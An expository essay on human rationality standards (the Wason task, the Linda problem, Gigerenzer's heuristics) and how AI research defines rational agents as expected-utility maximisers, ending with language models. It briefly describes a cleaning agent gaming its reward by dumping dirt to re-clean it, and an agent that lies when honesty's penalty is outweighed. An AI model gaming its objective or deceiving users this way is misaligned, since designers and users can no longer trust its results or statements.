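# Human rationality as a standard for artificial agents

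## What rationality means in the study of human thinking

Rationality is the quality of thinking and acting as good reasons require. Cognitive scientists judge people's rationality by whether they achieve their goals, whether their beliefs fit the evidence, and whether they deliberate well. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) adopted mainly the first of these standards. They usually define a rational agent as one that maximises the expected value of a performance measure, which is the designer's criterion for how well the agent has done. Treating the achievement of goals as the whole of rationality may leave out a good deal, or it may leave out nothing, because accuracy, the time and effort spent thinking, and even the revision of goals could all be included in the performance measure. Either view is hard to assess without knowing what the human standards are and how well people meet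 them.

### Three standards and one patient

Suppose a patient with a worn-out hip must choose between a replacement operation and a course of tablets and exercise. The patient wants to walk without pain for as many years as possible.

Instrumental rationality is acting so as to achieve one's goals as well as possible, given one's beliefs and resources. If a patient believes that an operation offers the best chance of walking without pain, and can afford it, then having it is instrumentally rational. Epistemic rationality is holding beliefs, and degrees of belief, that fit logic, the evidence and the world. In this example, it concerns the patient's beliefs about how often the operation succeeds and how often it goes wrong. Stanovich and West (2014), in *What intelligence tests miss*, define rational thinking in terms of much the same two kinds of rationality, and they treat experimental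 tasks from decision science as a working measure of it.

Procedural rationality is the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon's term for reaching decisions by appropriate deliberation, whatever the outcome. For Simon, this meant balancing the quality of a decision against the time and effort needed to make it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* explains. A patient who compares the options, asks the surgeon sensible questions and stops reading when more would add little has decided rationally in this sense, even if the operation then fails.

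Any one of these can fail while the other two hold. A patient might read the evidence correctly, think the choice through, decide on the operation, and then miss the appointment out of dread of hospitals. The beliefs and deliberation were sound, but the action defeats the patient's own goal. Another patient might have believed since childhood that one hip operation in five is fatal, because a great-uncle died during one. This patient weighs the options carefully and chooses the tablets, which is sensible given that belief, so only the belief is at fault. (One could object that a careful deliberator would have checked the figure. The border between a bad belief and bad deliberation isn't always sharp.) A third patient might know the odds but pick the operation because it comes first on the leaflet. The operation happens to be the best option, so the beliefs are accurate and the action serves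 the goal, but the patient barely deliberated.

All three standards take the patient's goal as given. An account of rationality that uses only such standards is called thin, and one that also judges the goals is called broad.

People who disagree about rationality are sometimes answering different questions. A normative standard states how an agent ought to reason or act, and a descriptive account states how agents in fact do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds prescriptive theories, which recommend what to do given both a normative standard and the agent's abilities. Its example is arithmetic. Peano's axioms, a short list of principles from which ordinary arithmetic follows, are the normative standard for adding. They do not describe how people do sums, and reading them aloud to six-year-olds would not teach them to add. A good curriculum is prescriptive. It depends on the axioms,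 which fix the right answers, and on facts about the learners, so a curriculum for adults will differ from one for children.

A common normative standard for a hip patient's decision is expected utility, the average value of an action's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A survey of how hip patients actually decide would be descriptive. Advice to write the risks down as a number of people out of a thousand, and to bring a friend, would be prescriptive.

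In *Human Rationality in Research*, an entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Hahn (2026) traces the normative standards of rationality to different periods: logic to antiquity, probability and decision theory to the seventeenth century, and game theory to the early twentieth. These standards overlap, since an error in classical logic also violates probability theory, and decision theory includes probability. Hahn thinks the set is incomplete because many questions that feel as if they should have more and less rational answers fall outside all of them.

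In *Normative and Descriptive Rationality* (2018), Besold and Uckelman sort psychologists' models into four families. In logic-based models, a belief is rational if it follows by valid reasoning from what the person already knows. In probability-based models, its rationality depends on the probabilities of the person's background beliefs, and in game-theoretic models, on the expected payoff of holding it. Models based on heuristics, or simple rules of thumb, often give up the classical idea of a norm altogether. All four families have problems. Game theory, for instance, has many competing notions of the best solution and no agreement on which is the most rational. The best-known problem concerns logic and probability, and it comes from two small puzzles.

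### Four cards and a bank teller

The psychologist Peter Wason published the first puzzle, the selection task, in the 1960s. The experimenter lays four cards on the table and explains that each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible sides show a D, another letter, a 3 and a 7. The experimenter then states a rule: if a card has a D on one side, it has a 3 on the other. The participant must select only the cards that need to be turned over to find out whether the rule is true of the four.

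The way to solve it is to ask, card by card, whether anything on the hidden side could make the rule false.

- The D could have some number other than 3 behind it, so it needs turning.
- The other letter can't matter, because the rule is only about Ds.
- The 3 is the tempting card, and turning it is useless. A D behind it would agree with the rule, and so would any other letter, since the rule does not reserve the 3s for the Ds.
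- The 7 could have a D behind it, and that would be a D without a 3. It needs turning.

So the answer is the D and the 7, which few people give. Ragni, Kola and Johnson-Laird (2017), in *The Wason Selection Task*, pooled 228 experiments and compared the four selections that the early studies had reported. With abstract rules like this one, 39 percent of those selections were the D and the 3, 36 percent were the D alone, and 19 percent were the D and the 7. These figures exclude other selections, so the share of all participants who solved the task is below 19 percent.

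Performance depends heavily on what the rule is about. The share of correct answers rose to 29 percent with everyday rules, such as one about destinations and means of transport, and to 64 percent with rules about what is permitted. A typical rule about permission is that anyone drinking beer must be over 19, and participants have to pick out the people who might be breaking it. Most people see at once that they should check the beer drinker's age and what the underage person is drinking. But the task changes along with the content. Participants now look for rule-breakers instead of testing whether a rule is true, and this leads them directly to the relevant cards.

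What goes on in people's heads is still unsettled: Ragni and colleagues count at least 15 theories. They managed to eliminate some. For each experiment they simulated 10,000 others in which participants chose every card independently, at the rates at which the real participants had chosen it. The real selections were reliably more predictable than the simulated ones, so people choose cards in combinations, and theories that treat the cards one at a time must be wrong. The theory that fitted best dates from 1970 and posits levels of insight. People with no insight pick only cards that the rule mentions. People with partial insight look at all four and add any further card that could verify the rule or, failing that, one that could falsify it. Those with complete insight pick only cards that could falsify it. (Johnson-Laird is an author of both the winning theory and the comparison.)

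The second puzzle, from Tversky and Kahneman's *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), describes a fictitious woman called Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice, and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. Participants ranked eight statements about her from most to least probable. One was that Linda is a bank teller, and another was that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement.

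Probability theory ranks those two without any knowledge of Linda. By the conjunction rule, P(A and B) can never exceed P(A), because every case in which both things hold is a case in which A holds. If 20 of a thousand women who fit the description are bank tellers, at most 20 can be feminist bank tellers. Yet 80 to 90 percent of participants judged the feminist bank teller more probable than the bank teller. Even the critics Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999), in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, accept that figure as a description of what people answered. Statistical training did not prevent this ranking. Tversky and Kahneman tested three groups: students with no background in statistics, graduate and medical students who had taken at least one course, and doctoral students in decision science. On average, all three groups ranked the conjunction above its less likely part.

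Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people judge probability by representativeness, which is roughly how well a case matches a mental model. They asked 88 other students to rank the statements by how much Linda resembled the typical member of each class, and 85 percent put the feminist first, the feminist bank teller second and the bank teller last. That ranking is reasonable as a judgement of resemblance but not of probability, because adding a detail can never make a description more probable, even if it makes the description fit better.

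### The dispute over human irrationality

Some researchers drew very gloomy conclusions from results like these. The essay *Ending the Rationality Wars* collects several, including the claim that people fall victim to "inevitable illusions" when they reason about probability.

The case for a pessimistic view of human rationality is strongest where the norm is hardest to dispute, and the conjunction rule is among the hardest to dispute. Tversky and Kahneman point out that it also holds in the main rivals to standard probability theory, so adopting one of those theories would not excuse violating it. The errors also tend to go in one direction and occur even among people with statistical training, which suggests that they are not just lapses of attention. Errors in judging probability can have serious consequences. Stanovich and West give the example of a virus that infects 1 person in 1,000,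 with a test that catches every case but also gives a false alarm for 5 percent of healthy people. Asked how likely it is that a randomly chosen person who tests positive has the virus, people most often answer 95 percent. But of 1,000 people, one is infected and about 50 of the other 999 test positive by mistake, so the chance is about 1 in 51, or 2 percent. A patient who believes the 95 percent figure may agree to treatment for a disease they almost certainly do not have.

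Gerd Gigerenzer, a psychologist at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin, has led the opposition since about 1990. He argues, in part, that experimenters misread their participants. "Probable" has several non-mathematical meanings in ordinary speech, such as plausible, credible, or supported by what one has just heard. Listeners normally assume that what a speaker tells them is relevant, and the description of Linda would be irrelevant if the experimenter meant the mathematical sense, so participants have reason to choose another. Hertwig and Gigerenzer gave the problem to 18 students in Munich, 15 of whom violated the conjunction rule, and then asked them to paraphrase "probability" for someone who did not know the term. Only 7 of the 39 paraphrases were mathematical, and 12 of the 15 students who had violated the rule gave no mathematical paraphrase at all. As Gigerenzer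 stresses in *The rationality wars* (2024), the fallacy largely disappears when experimenters ask for counts instead: of 100 people like Linda, how many are bank tellers, and how many are bank tellers and active feminists? Tversky and Kahneman had noticed the same effect, but they thought it occurred because counts draw people's attention to the inclusion of one class in another.

I̶t seems that misreading can't be the whole story.

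In one experiment in the 1983 paper, participants estimated how many seven-letter words in four pages of a novel would end in "ing", or how many would have "n" as the sixth letter. Every seven-letter word ending in "ing" has "n" as its sixth letter, yet the median estimates were 13.4 for the first question and 4.7 for the second. No participant saw both questions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but plausibility cannot explain estimates of word counts. Another defence is that people take "bank teller" to mean "bank teller who is not a feminist". Collins, in *Debating the conjunction fallacy*, reproduces a result that counts against this. Each person saw only one of the two statements, and the conjunction was still ranked as more probable on average, with a mean rank of 3.3 against 4.4 (1 being the most probable). My best summary of the evidence is that people understand the rule but often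 fail to apply it unless something makes it clear that one category includes the other.

Gigerenzer's deeper objection is that the norms don't apply to every decision. Leonard Savage, the statistician who gave expected utility theory its axioms for subjective probabilities, confined the theory to small worlds, in which the agent knows every possible future state and every consequence. He thought it "ridiculous" to apply the theory where unforeseen events could happen. A lottery is a small world, but twenty years with a new hip are not, because the patient may fall ill with something else or a better treatment may appear. Gigerenzer argues that in large worlds like this there is often no optimal answer to compute, and that people do well there by using simple rules suited to their surroundings.

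Ecological rationality is the idea that a way of deciding is rational to the extent that it suits the environment in which the agent uses it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares it to foraging. A bird does better picking insects off leaves than chasing them through the air when many insects are on the plants and few are flying, but the reverse may hold elsewhere.

One such rule is take-the-best. A patient comparing two hospitals looks first at the most predictive cue, say the complication rate. If the hospitals differ on it, the patient chooses by that cue and ignores the rest. Otherwise, the patient moves on to the next cue. If the proper weights of the cues fall off as 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, all the later cues together can never outweigh the first one on which the hospitals differ, so no weighted sum of the cues can predict better than take-the-best.

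Simple rules can even beat complicated ones, for a statistical reason. When one measures error by squared distance, the expected error of a prediction splits into parts:

error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is how far a model's predictions are off on average, and variance is how much they would change if the model had learned from a different sample. A flexible model that learns from few cases fits chance patterns in them, so its variance is high. A rule that ignores most of the information has more bias, but its variance may be so much lower that its total error is smaller. Gigerenzer reports data sets on which simple heuristics predicted as well as or better than standard machine-learning methods such as random forests.

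This is a good argument against assuming that more information and more calculation always help, but it doesn't show that people's rules of thumb are generally good. The sum above holds for squared error but not for some other measures. In tests of simple linear models, nearly every benchmark data set had a simple model that did well on it, but no single model did well on all of them. Someone has to pick the right rule for each problem, and a defence of human rationality needs to explain how people do that.

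The two camps also disagree about how much harm the errors do. Gigerenzer and two colleagues searched more than a thousand articles on supposed biases for evidence of lower earnings, worse health or shorter lives, and found none. Stanovich and West link poor thinking to unsuitable medical treatments, unvaccinated children and expensive financial mistakes. These claims are partly compatible, because Gigerenzer's search concerned departures from logical norms, while many of the failures Stanovich and West list come from ignorance of risks or from overconfidence. The search also doesn't establish that the biases are harmless, particularly if few of the experiments followed anyone outside the laboratory.

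Gigerenzer's work with doctors offers some support to both sides, since it found poor reasoning and a quick way to improve it. About 80 percent of 1,000 gynaecologists in continuing education could not work out what a positive mammogram meant for a woman's chance of having breast cancer. After an hour's teaching that used counts instead of percentages, almost all of them could.

### Why rationality is not intelligence

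Stanovich and West have spent much of their careers testing whether more intelligent people make fewer of these mistakes. Intelligence tests don't directly measure whether someone makes good decisions or fits their beliefs to the evidence, so only data can show whether intelligence and rationality are linked.

Intelligence is only modestly correlated with rational thinking. On many tasks of probabilistic and scientific reasoning, Stanovich and West report correlations with intelligence of roughly .20 to .35, which means the two scores share only about 4 to 12 percent of their variation. Student samples contain a narrow range of ability, which lowers correlations, but Stanovich and West judge that correcting for this still leaves plenty of room for intelligent people to be irrational. Myside bias, the habit of weighing evidence from one's own point of view, is almost unrelated to intelligence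 in university samples. So are framing effects and the conjunction fallacy when each participant sees only one version of the problem.

The most familiar example of the difference between being able to calculate and being disposed to check is a problem about a bat and a ball. Together they cost £1.10, and the bat costs £1 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? Many people answer 10 pence, including large numbers of students at MIT, Princeton and Harvard. But if the ball cost 10 pence, the bat would cost £1.10 and the total would be £1.20. The correct answer is 5 pence. These students can certainly do the arithmetic, but they did not stop to check their answer.

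Stanovich and West therefore set out to build a rationality test to complement the IQ test, which became the Comprehensive Assessment of Rational Thinking. Their 2014 design has two main parts. Fluid rationality covers thinking dispositions, beginning with resistance to "miserly" processing of the bat-and-ball kind. Crystallised rationality covers both helpful knowledge, including probability, scientific method, logic, risks and personal finance, and harmful knowledge, such as belief in astrology. The tasks come from the experimental literature and test abilities that include keeping preferences consistent under different framings, weighing short-term rewards sensibly, attending to base rates and having realistic confidence in one's own knowledge. These components are so varied that no single type of question can represent them all, as a pattern puzzle can represent fluid intelligence.

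Scoring any such test requires deciding which answers are right, which reopens the dispute over norms. On a framing item, for example, people are marked wrong if their choice changes when the same facts are worded differently. But Gigerenzer cites research in which the wording carries information that listeners are right to use. A surgeon who tells a patient that 90 percent survive an operation, rather than that 10 percent die, may well be recommending it. A patient who takes the hint has understood the surgeon but would be marked wrong on a framing item.

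## How AI came to define rationality as achieving goals

Psychologists can study how people reason without settling the dispute over how they should reason. But someone building an artificial agent has to decide in advance what it ought to do, and AI researchers have mostly done this by specifying a goal and evaluating how well the agent achieves it.

AI began with logic and turned to goals later. In Progress-Focused's *Interview with Keith Stanovich* (2009), Stanovich complains about a caricature that reduces rationality to solving the syllogisms of an introductory philosophy course. AI's starting point was fairly close to that caricature.

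### From sound inference to expected utility

Doyle (1992), in *Rationality and its Roles in Reasoning*, calls the starting point logicism, the view that a machine thinks well if its beliefs are consistent and its inferences sound. He sums up its guidance as "If it's sound, do it!" But soundness doesn't separate the inferences worth making from the rest. "The floor is dirty" implies "the floor is dirty or the moon is made of cheese", and a machine could keep adding conclusions like that forever without cleaning anything.

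Allen Newell, who had developed an early problem-solving program with Herbert Simon, made goals central to his account of rationality. Engineers can describe the same computer at several levels, such as the voltages in its circuits, the bits they stand for, and the symbols a program manipulates. In *The Knowledge Level*, Newell (1981) proposed a higher level, at which one describes a system only by its knowledge, its goals and the actions it can take. Behaviour at this level follows his principle of rationality: an agent selects an action if it knows that the action will lead to one of its goals.

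This principle is descriptive. Newell wanted to predict what an agent will do, much as people expect a friend to turn up at a restaurant if the friend knows where it is and has promised to come. Such a prediction doesn't require knowing how the agent works inside. Newell compares the principle to Fermat's principle that light takes the quickest path, which also predicts an outcome without describing a mechanism.

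Unlike Fermat's principle, Newell's does not define a best option. If two actions both lead to the goal, both are acceptable, and something else has to decide between them. If there are two goals, the agent favours actions that serve both. Beyond that, it needs preferences between goals and some way of handling risk, such as expected value. Newell knew that decision theorists had worked this out, but denied that any extension of the principle would always determine what an agent does. In Frank Stockton's story *The Lady, or the Tiger?*, a princess signals to her lover which of two doors to open. Behind one is a tiger, and behind the other is her rival, whom he would have to marry. Even if we knew everything the princess knows, we could not work out which door she chose.

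Doyle thought Newell's principle was almost as indiscriminate as "If it's sound, do it!" A goal specifies what an agent wants, but not how much more it wants one thing than another, and most realistic tasks involve efficiency. Doyle's alternative was the economists' standard, which is to choose the option one most prefers. If an agent's preferences are complete and consistent, a utility function can represent them by assigning higher numbers to options the agent likes better. When the outcome of an action is uncertain, the agent compares expected utilities:

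EU(A) = Σ p(S | A) × U(S)

The sum runs over every state S that could result from action A. The term p(S | A) is the probability of that state if the agent takes the action, and U(S) is the state's utility. In Doyle's example, an action leads to a state worth 5 with probability 0.1 and one worth 7 with probability 0.9, so its expected utility is 0.5 + 6.3 = 6.8. A rational agent takes an action whose expected utility is at least as high as that of any alternative. Averaging utilities rather than the quantities behind them matters because, as Doyle points out, a bicycle that fits the average rider serves a mixed group of tall adults and short children badly.

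The word "utility" had lost much of its meaning by the time it reached AI. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham used it to mean pleasure minus pain. Doyle recounts that explaining everyday actions on this basis meant supposing "some rather exotic pleasures and pains", so economists abandoned the psychology but kept the idea of maximising utility. Big Questions Online's *How Can Science Help Us Make Better Choices?* describes the result as a refinement, in which economists and cognitive scientists turned the pursuit of goals into technical rules. Thoma (2021) sets out a common reading of expected utility theory in which probabilities take the place of beliefs and utilities take the place of desires. On this reading, someone drinks from a mug because they think it probably contains coffee and they prefer drinking coffee to the alternatives.

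### A vacuum cleaner and its score

The standard definition of a rational agent in AI comes from a textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. Their chapter *Intelligent Agents* defines an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through actuators. The agent function specifies an action for every possible percept sequence, the full history of what the agent has perceived, and the agent program is the software that implements this function. A performance measure scores the sequence of states the environment goes through. A rational agent always takes the action with the highest expected score, given its percept sequence so far and its built-in knowledge.

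Their running example is a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares, A and B. It perceives which square it is on and whether that square is dirty, and it can move left, move right, suck or do nothing. Suppose the designer awards one point for each clean square at each time step and deducts one point for each move. The cleaner is on A, which is clean. Ten steps remain, clean squares stay clean, and the designer has built into the cleaner a probability of 0.2 that B is dirty.

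If the cleaner stays on A, it scores 20 if B is clean and 10 if B is dirty. If it moves to B and B is clean, it scores 19, because the move subtracts one point. If B is dirty, the cleaner moves in the first step and sucks up the dirt in the second, so it earns points for B in nine of the ten steps, and its total is 10 + 9 − 1 = 18.

EU(stay) = 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 20 = 18

EU(go) = 0.2 × 18 + 0.8 × 19 = 18.8

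Going is therefore rational, even though the trip will be wasted four times out of five. If the designer raises the penalty for moving to two points without changing the floor or the machine, the expected utility of going falls to 17.8 and the rational choice is to stay.

Much therefore depends on the performance measure, which Russell and Norvig warn is easy to get wrong. If the designer rewards the amount of dirt cleaned up, a rational cleaner can keep dumping the dirt back on the floor and cleaning it up again. They also insist that the measure should score the environment, not the agent's opinion of itself. Otherwise, an agent could become perfectly rational by deluding itself about how well it was doing.

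### What fell away and what designers gained

This transfer left out part of the human idea of rationality. The agent still has beliefs, in the form of probabilities, but they are no longer judged separately. Doyle says that incorrect information can make an agent perform badly without making it less rational. If B is dirty only one time in fifty, the cleaner that goes to look is still rational, because it acted on a probability of 0.2.

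Russell and Norvig bring back part of the epistemic standard as a means of achieving goals. Crossing a busy road without looking isn't rational, even if the walker has seen no lorry, because looking first improves the expected result. For the same reason, a rational agent should learn from what it perceives. But this reason applies only to beliefs that could affect what the agent does, whereas epistemic rationality, as cognitive scientists use the term, also covers beliefs that could not.

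When rationality is defined as achieving goals, an agent no longer has to deliberate well to be rational. Doyle observes that a fixed rule which always gives the same answer is rational whenever that answer is the best one. Copying a well-informed travelling companion can be rational too. He calls such choices implicitly rational, in contrast to explicitly rational choices, which the agent reaches by calculating and comparing. AI designers normally prefer the implicit kind because it takes less computation. The agent no longer has to be able to explain its choices either. Newell notes in a footnote to the principle of rationality that it isn't meant to address the philosophical idea that a rational agent can give reasons for what it does.

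For an engineer, these omissions are mostly advantages. *What Is AI?*, which opens a later edition of Russell and Norvig's book, gives two reasons for preferring the rational-agent approach. First, it is more general than an approach based on correct inference, because inference is only one way of acting well. Recoiling from a hot stove, for example, is a reflex that usually works better than deliberating. Second, it is easier to develop scientifically, because the standard is mathematically precise and designers can sometimes work back from it to an agent that provably meets it. Russell and Norvig say this can be done for a vacuum-cleaning agent that follows the simple rule "suck if the square is dirty, otherwise move to the other square". If the agent earns a point for each clean square at each of 1,000 time steps, with no penalty for moving, no other agent has a higher expected score.

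The definition is also easy to test, because an agent's success can be scored. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2023), in *(Ir)rationality in AI*, note that rational behaviour is often easier to assess than rational reasoning because it is easier to observe. A designer can replace a lookup table with a planner or a neural network and compare the two on the same scale. Economics, statistics and control theory also maximise or minimise some quantity, so AI researchers could borrow their mathematics.

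Despite this success, AI researchers did not examine the concept much. In *Rationality-Guided AGI as Cognitive Systems*, Abdel-Fattah, Besold and colleagues (2012) found that the field had paid surprisingly little attention to a theory of rationality, and suggested that researchers modelling specific abilities had found the concept too broad to be of interest. A decade later, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi still found no agreed definition. Russell has distinguished four notions of rationality, which differ mainly in how they allow for limited computing power, but all four rest on maximising expected utility.

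### Is a utility maximiser "ethical" rather than "rational"?

Besold and Uckelman, in *Normative and Descriptive Rationality*, argue that "rational" is the wrong word for these agents. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. AI researchers call an agent rational if it maximises expected utility.
2. They use the word normatively, to judge whether the agent acted as it should.
3. Maximising utility, when it serves as a norm for judging conduct, is an ethical standard. It underlies utilitarianism and other consequentialist theories, which judge actions by their consequences.
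4. "Rational" and "ethical" therefore pick out the same actions, and nobody can act rationally but unethically, or ethically but irrationally.
5. Acting rationally and acting ethically are different things, and a theory should keep them apart.
6. So rationality cannot be the same as maximising utility.

They conclude that agents that merely fit means to ends should be called "ethical", leaving "rational" for a broader concept that keeps its connection with reasons. They insist that the dispute is about the concept, not the terminology.

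The third step is the weak one. Besold and Uckelman concede that utility maximisation need not have any moral quality in itself, but say that it acquires one when we use it to judge whether a person has acted well. But many norms are not moral norms. A wrong sum, for example, breaks the norms of arithmetic but is not immoral. A utility function also need not count anyone else's welfare, as a utilitarian's must. Suppose a robot's utility is the value of the jewellery it steals. By Russell and Norvig's definition, it is rational if it chooses the right houses to rob, but by almost any ethical theory it acts badly. An agent can therefore easily be rational and unethical, yet the proposed terminology would call this robot "ethical". Rationality and ethics coincide only if the designer writes a sound moral theory into the performance measure.

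Besold and Uckelman consider the objection that many people reject utilitarianism. They reply that the utility-maximising robot would then not be ethical, but that it would also be unclear whether it was rational, since calling it rational would allow an agent to be both rational and unethical. Their reluctance to allow this is in tension with one of their complaints about the AI definition, which is that it rules out agents that are rational but unethical. They would accept that being rational entails being ethical, provided that rationality also involves something more.

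Their stronger argument concerns what that "something more" might be. If rationality is only utility maximisation, then human rationality is reduced to having consistent preferences, and Besold and Uckelman think this redefines the word "beyond recognition". In ordinary use, being rational partly means having reasons and being able to respond to them. Their objection is that the AI definition leaves this out, which does not depend on any link between utility and ethics. Defenders of the definition have a general answer to objections about omissions.

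### Can the utility function absorb everything?

If something matters, the designer can write it into the utility function. Doyle describes utility as a measure that combines every dimension of worth, and Russell and Norvig apply the idea to an automated taxi, whose performance measure covers safety, speed, legality, comfort and profit. A designer who values accurate beliefs, quick decisions or good explanations can reward those too.

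Whether this answer says anything depends on when one writes the function. If the designer fixes it beforehand, it has consequences that could prove awkward. A cleaner that keeps shuttling between two clean squares is rational when moving is free and irrational when moving costs a point, and anyone can check which. But someone who watches the agent first and chooses the function afterwards can make any behaviour look rational. Let f be any agent function whatever, and let h be a complete history of what the agent perceived and did. Now define

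U(h) = 1 if every action in h is the one that f prescribes, and 0 otherwise.

For any agent behaviour f, there is a utility function that gives the maximum score of 1 to an agent that follows f. Russell and Norvig describe a dung beetle that loses its ball of dung on the way to the nest but still goes through the motions of plugging the entrance. Even this beetle gets the maximum score if f describes what it does. Saying that an agent maximises some utility function therefore doesn't rule out any behaviour.

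Newell saw the danger. Theorists can construct systems that always determine an agent's action, he says in a footnote, but only by giving the agent a complete set of preferences that directly specify what it selects in every situation. Its knowledge of the task then does no work in connecting actions with goals, and so the move "actually abandons the enterprise". Bentham's followers had been in similar trouble with their exotic pleasures. Doyle's own discussion of lotteries shows how small the first step is. Someone who gambles to make money is irrational, because prolonged play predictably loses it, but the same person may be rational if they also want entertainment. That's a sensible correction if the gambler enjoys the evening. It explains nothing if the only evidence of enjoyment is that they keep buying tickets. (The philosopher Karl Popper said of a rationality principle that he used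 in social science that it was nearly empty and strictly speaking false, though he still found it very useful.)

Two restrictions make the general answer more informative. Someone has to specify the utility function independently of the behaviour it is used to judge. It also helps if the function scores results in the world, as Russell and Norvig recommend, rather than the actions themselves, because then the agent's beliefs about how actions lead to results matter again.

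A designer who can write a value into a utility function still has to decide which value to write. Russell and Norvig imagine two cleaners with the same average cleanliness, one that does a mediocre job all the time and another that cleans energetically but takes long breaks. A designer could write a measure that favours either one, but the definition of a rational agent doesn't determine which to favour. Similarly, a designer who wants to reward accurate beliefs needs a theory of epistemic rationality to define accuracy. Once someone has that definition, the designer can include it in the utility function.

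Russell and Norvig have themselves come to doubt that designers can give a machine a complete and correct objective in practice. *What Is AI?* calls the approach the standard model and says that it is probably not the right one in the long run, because it assumes that they can. A chess program gets its objective from the rules of chess. The objective of a self-driving car is harder to specify, because a car designed only for safety would never leave the garage.

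### Two designs that kept more of the human picture

Some researchers built agents that represent beliefs and goals separately instead of combining everything into a single score. The best-known are belief-desire-intention agents. Kibble's *Communication Breakdown?* describes their beliefs as data structures that represent parts of the world, their desires as representing preferences, and their intentions as representing the course of action currently chosen. A delivery robot of this kind might believe that the lift is broken, desire to get a parcel to the third floor, and intend to take the ramp. The agent's beliefs and desires together limit what it can intend. The design therefore distinguishes wanting something from having chosen a way to get it, which an expected utility calculation does not.

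Kibble, drawing on the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, thinks that this still falls short of rationality. Habermas recognises three roots of rationality: the epistemic, which concerns knowledge of facts and of how to do things; the teleological, which concerns choosing means to an end; and the communicative, which concerns being able and willing to defend what one says. On this view, a speaker who asserts something implicitly claims that it is true, that the speaker is sincere, and that the remark is appropriate under the relevant social norms. A listener may challenge any of these claims, and a rational speaker responds with evidence or argument. Belief-desire-intention agents combine elements of the epistemic and teleological roots, but their designers typically treat language as one more kind of action that the agent plans to get results.

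An agent that chooses its words for their effect on the listener will tell the truth when that works best. A designer can penalise false statements, but the agent will still make them when the benefit outweighs the penalty, and Kibble argues that social norms such as honesty cannot be reduced to instrumental reasoning. However, not everything such an agent lacks is necessarily rationality. A chess program that can't defend its moves may still choose excellent ones, and many people would call its choices rational even if it communicates poorly. Habermas's standard seems most relevant when people have to decide whether to rely on what a machine tells them.

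The philosopher John Pollock kept epistemic cognition (working out what to believe) and practical cognition (working out what to do) as separate processes in OSCAR, the artificial agent he built to test his theory of rational thought. In *Rational Cognition*, he rejects the idea, which he says has been common in AI, that the two are a single process applied to different subjects.

One of his arguments is that treating the adoption of a belief as just another action leads to an infinite regress. To decide what to do, an agent needs beliefs about its situation. It would first have to decide whether to adopt those beliefs, which would require further beliefs, and so on. Deciding what to do can't be reduced to deciding what to believe either, because an agent can conclude that it ought to do something and still not do it.

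Pollock's other argument concerns ties. If Jones says it is raining, Smith says it isn't, and you trust them equally, you should withhold judgement. But Buridan's ass, the donkey of medieval legend that starved between two equally attractive bales of hay because it couldn't choose, was being irrational. It should have picked one at random. So equal reasons call for abstention in matters of belief and for an arbitrary choice in matters of action. (This second argument may be weaker than it looks. Abstaining about the rain usually costs nothing, whereas abstaining from hay is fatal, so a utility maximiser might behave just as Pollock recommends in both cases.)

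For Pollock, the point of epistemic cognition is to provide the information that practical cognition needs, and true beliefs are valuable only as far as they help an agent achieve its practical aims. An agent that believed everything would have many true beliefs, one that believed nothing would have no false ones, and one that believed only trivialities of the form "P or not P" would have only true ones. None of these policies would help an agent do anything. Sometimes a rough approximation is more useful than the truth. To cross a lawn, it helps more to know that people who walk over tricycles tend to fall than to solve a problem in quantum mechanics.

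Pollock's position therefore partly supports the AI definition and partly limits it. The regress shows that an agent cannot choose all its beliefs by calculating which ones would be useful. A designer can still judge the agent's whole way of forming beliefs by how well it serves the agent's goals, which in Doyle's terms makes the beliefs implicitly rational. Achieving goals could be the reason for having an epistemic standard even if the agent has to form each belief from the evidence, without considering its goals.

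### Language models, trained for one thing and judged by another

The definition fits language models less well than it fits vacuum cleaners. Given some text, a model calculates how probable each possible next fragment is, and the program running it picks one and repeats the process. This process uses no explicit utility function. Developers do train the model on an objective, which at first is to predict text well, but they apply that score from outside, and the finished model need not contain any representation of it.

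Russell and Norvig's definition can still apply to language models, because it never required an agent to contain its own performance measure. But somebody has to say which measure is in use. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi observe that language models can appear irrational. They attribute this to people evaluating the models by criteria that differ from the goals their developers set, not to the models failing at those goals. Suppose a model is continuing a story in which a hurried student tackles the bat-and-ball problem. The most likely continuation may well be "10 pence". That would be a good prediction, but a user who wanted to know the price of the ball would be right to complain that the answer is wrong.

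Doyle wrote in 1992 that an artificial agent's preferences may differ from its designer's, and that both may differ from what users and bystanders want. These differences may be intended, or they may arise from the designer's error or because the agent has changed with experience. For systems that help people make decisions in fields such as medicine or diplomacy, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi want developers to define clear criteria for the output and align the training objective with those criteria. Training a model further to answer questions and carry out tasks partly achieves this, but it also makes the model's overall objective harder to state.

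The mismatch can't excuse every mistake. Like the utility function, it can be abused, because one can always say that a model which got something wrong was succeeding at something else. The mismatch explains a mistake only if one states the training objective first and then checks whether the mistake serves it. The answer "10 pence" does serve it if hurried students really say that. But a model that gives two different prices for the ball in one short answer has also predicted badly, because hardly anyone writes like that.

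## Whether machines should reason as people do or as people ought to

A language model that answers "10 pence" to the bat-and-ball problem gives the same answer as many people but gets the arithmetic wrong, since the correct answer is 5 pence. Besold and Uckelman conclude in *Normative and Descriptive Rationality* that the norm for artificial agents has to be a description of how people actually reason, mistakes included.

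### The case for copying people

Besold and Uckelman argue that a machine should reason in a human-like way, and that "we want it to reason as we do rather than as we ought". They reason that people fear the unfamiliar, so a machine that behaves chaotically will frighten them, and that people need to understand a machine to work with it. A doctor, for instance, has more reason to trust a prediction if the model behind it makes sense. They add that human reasoning is the only commonly acknowledged example of rationality. Because people often violate logic and probability theory, a machine that never did so would not be reasoning as people do.

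On this view, a description of how people reason is also a standard for how machines should reason. A psychologist who reports that most people commit the conjunction fallacy is only describing them, but a designer who accepted the argument would have to aim to reproduce the fallacy in the machine.

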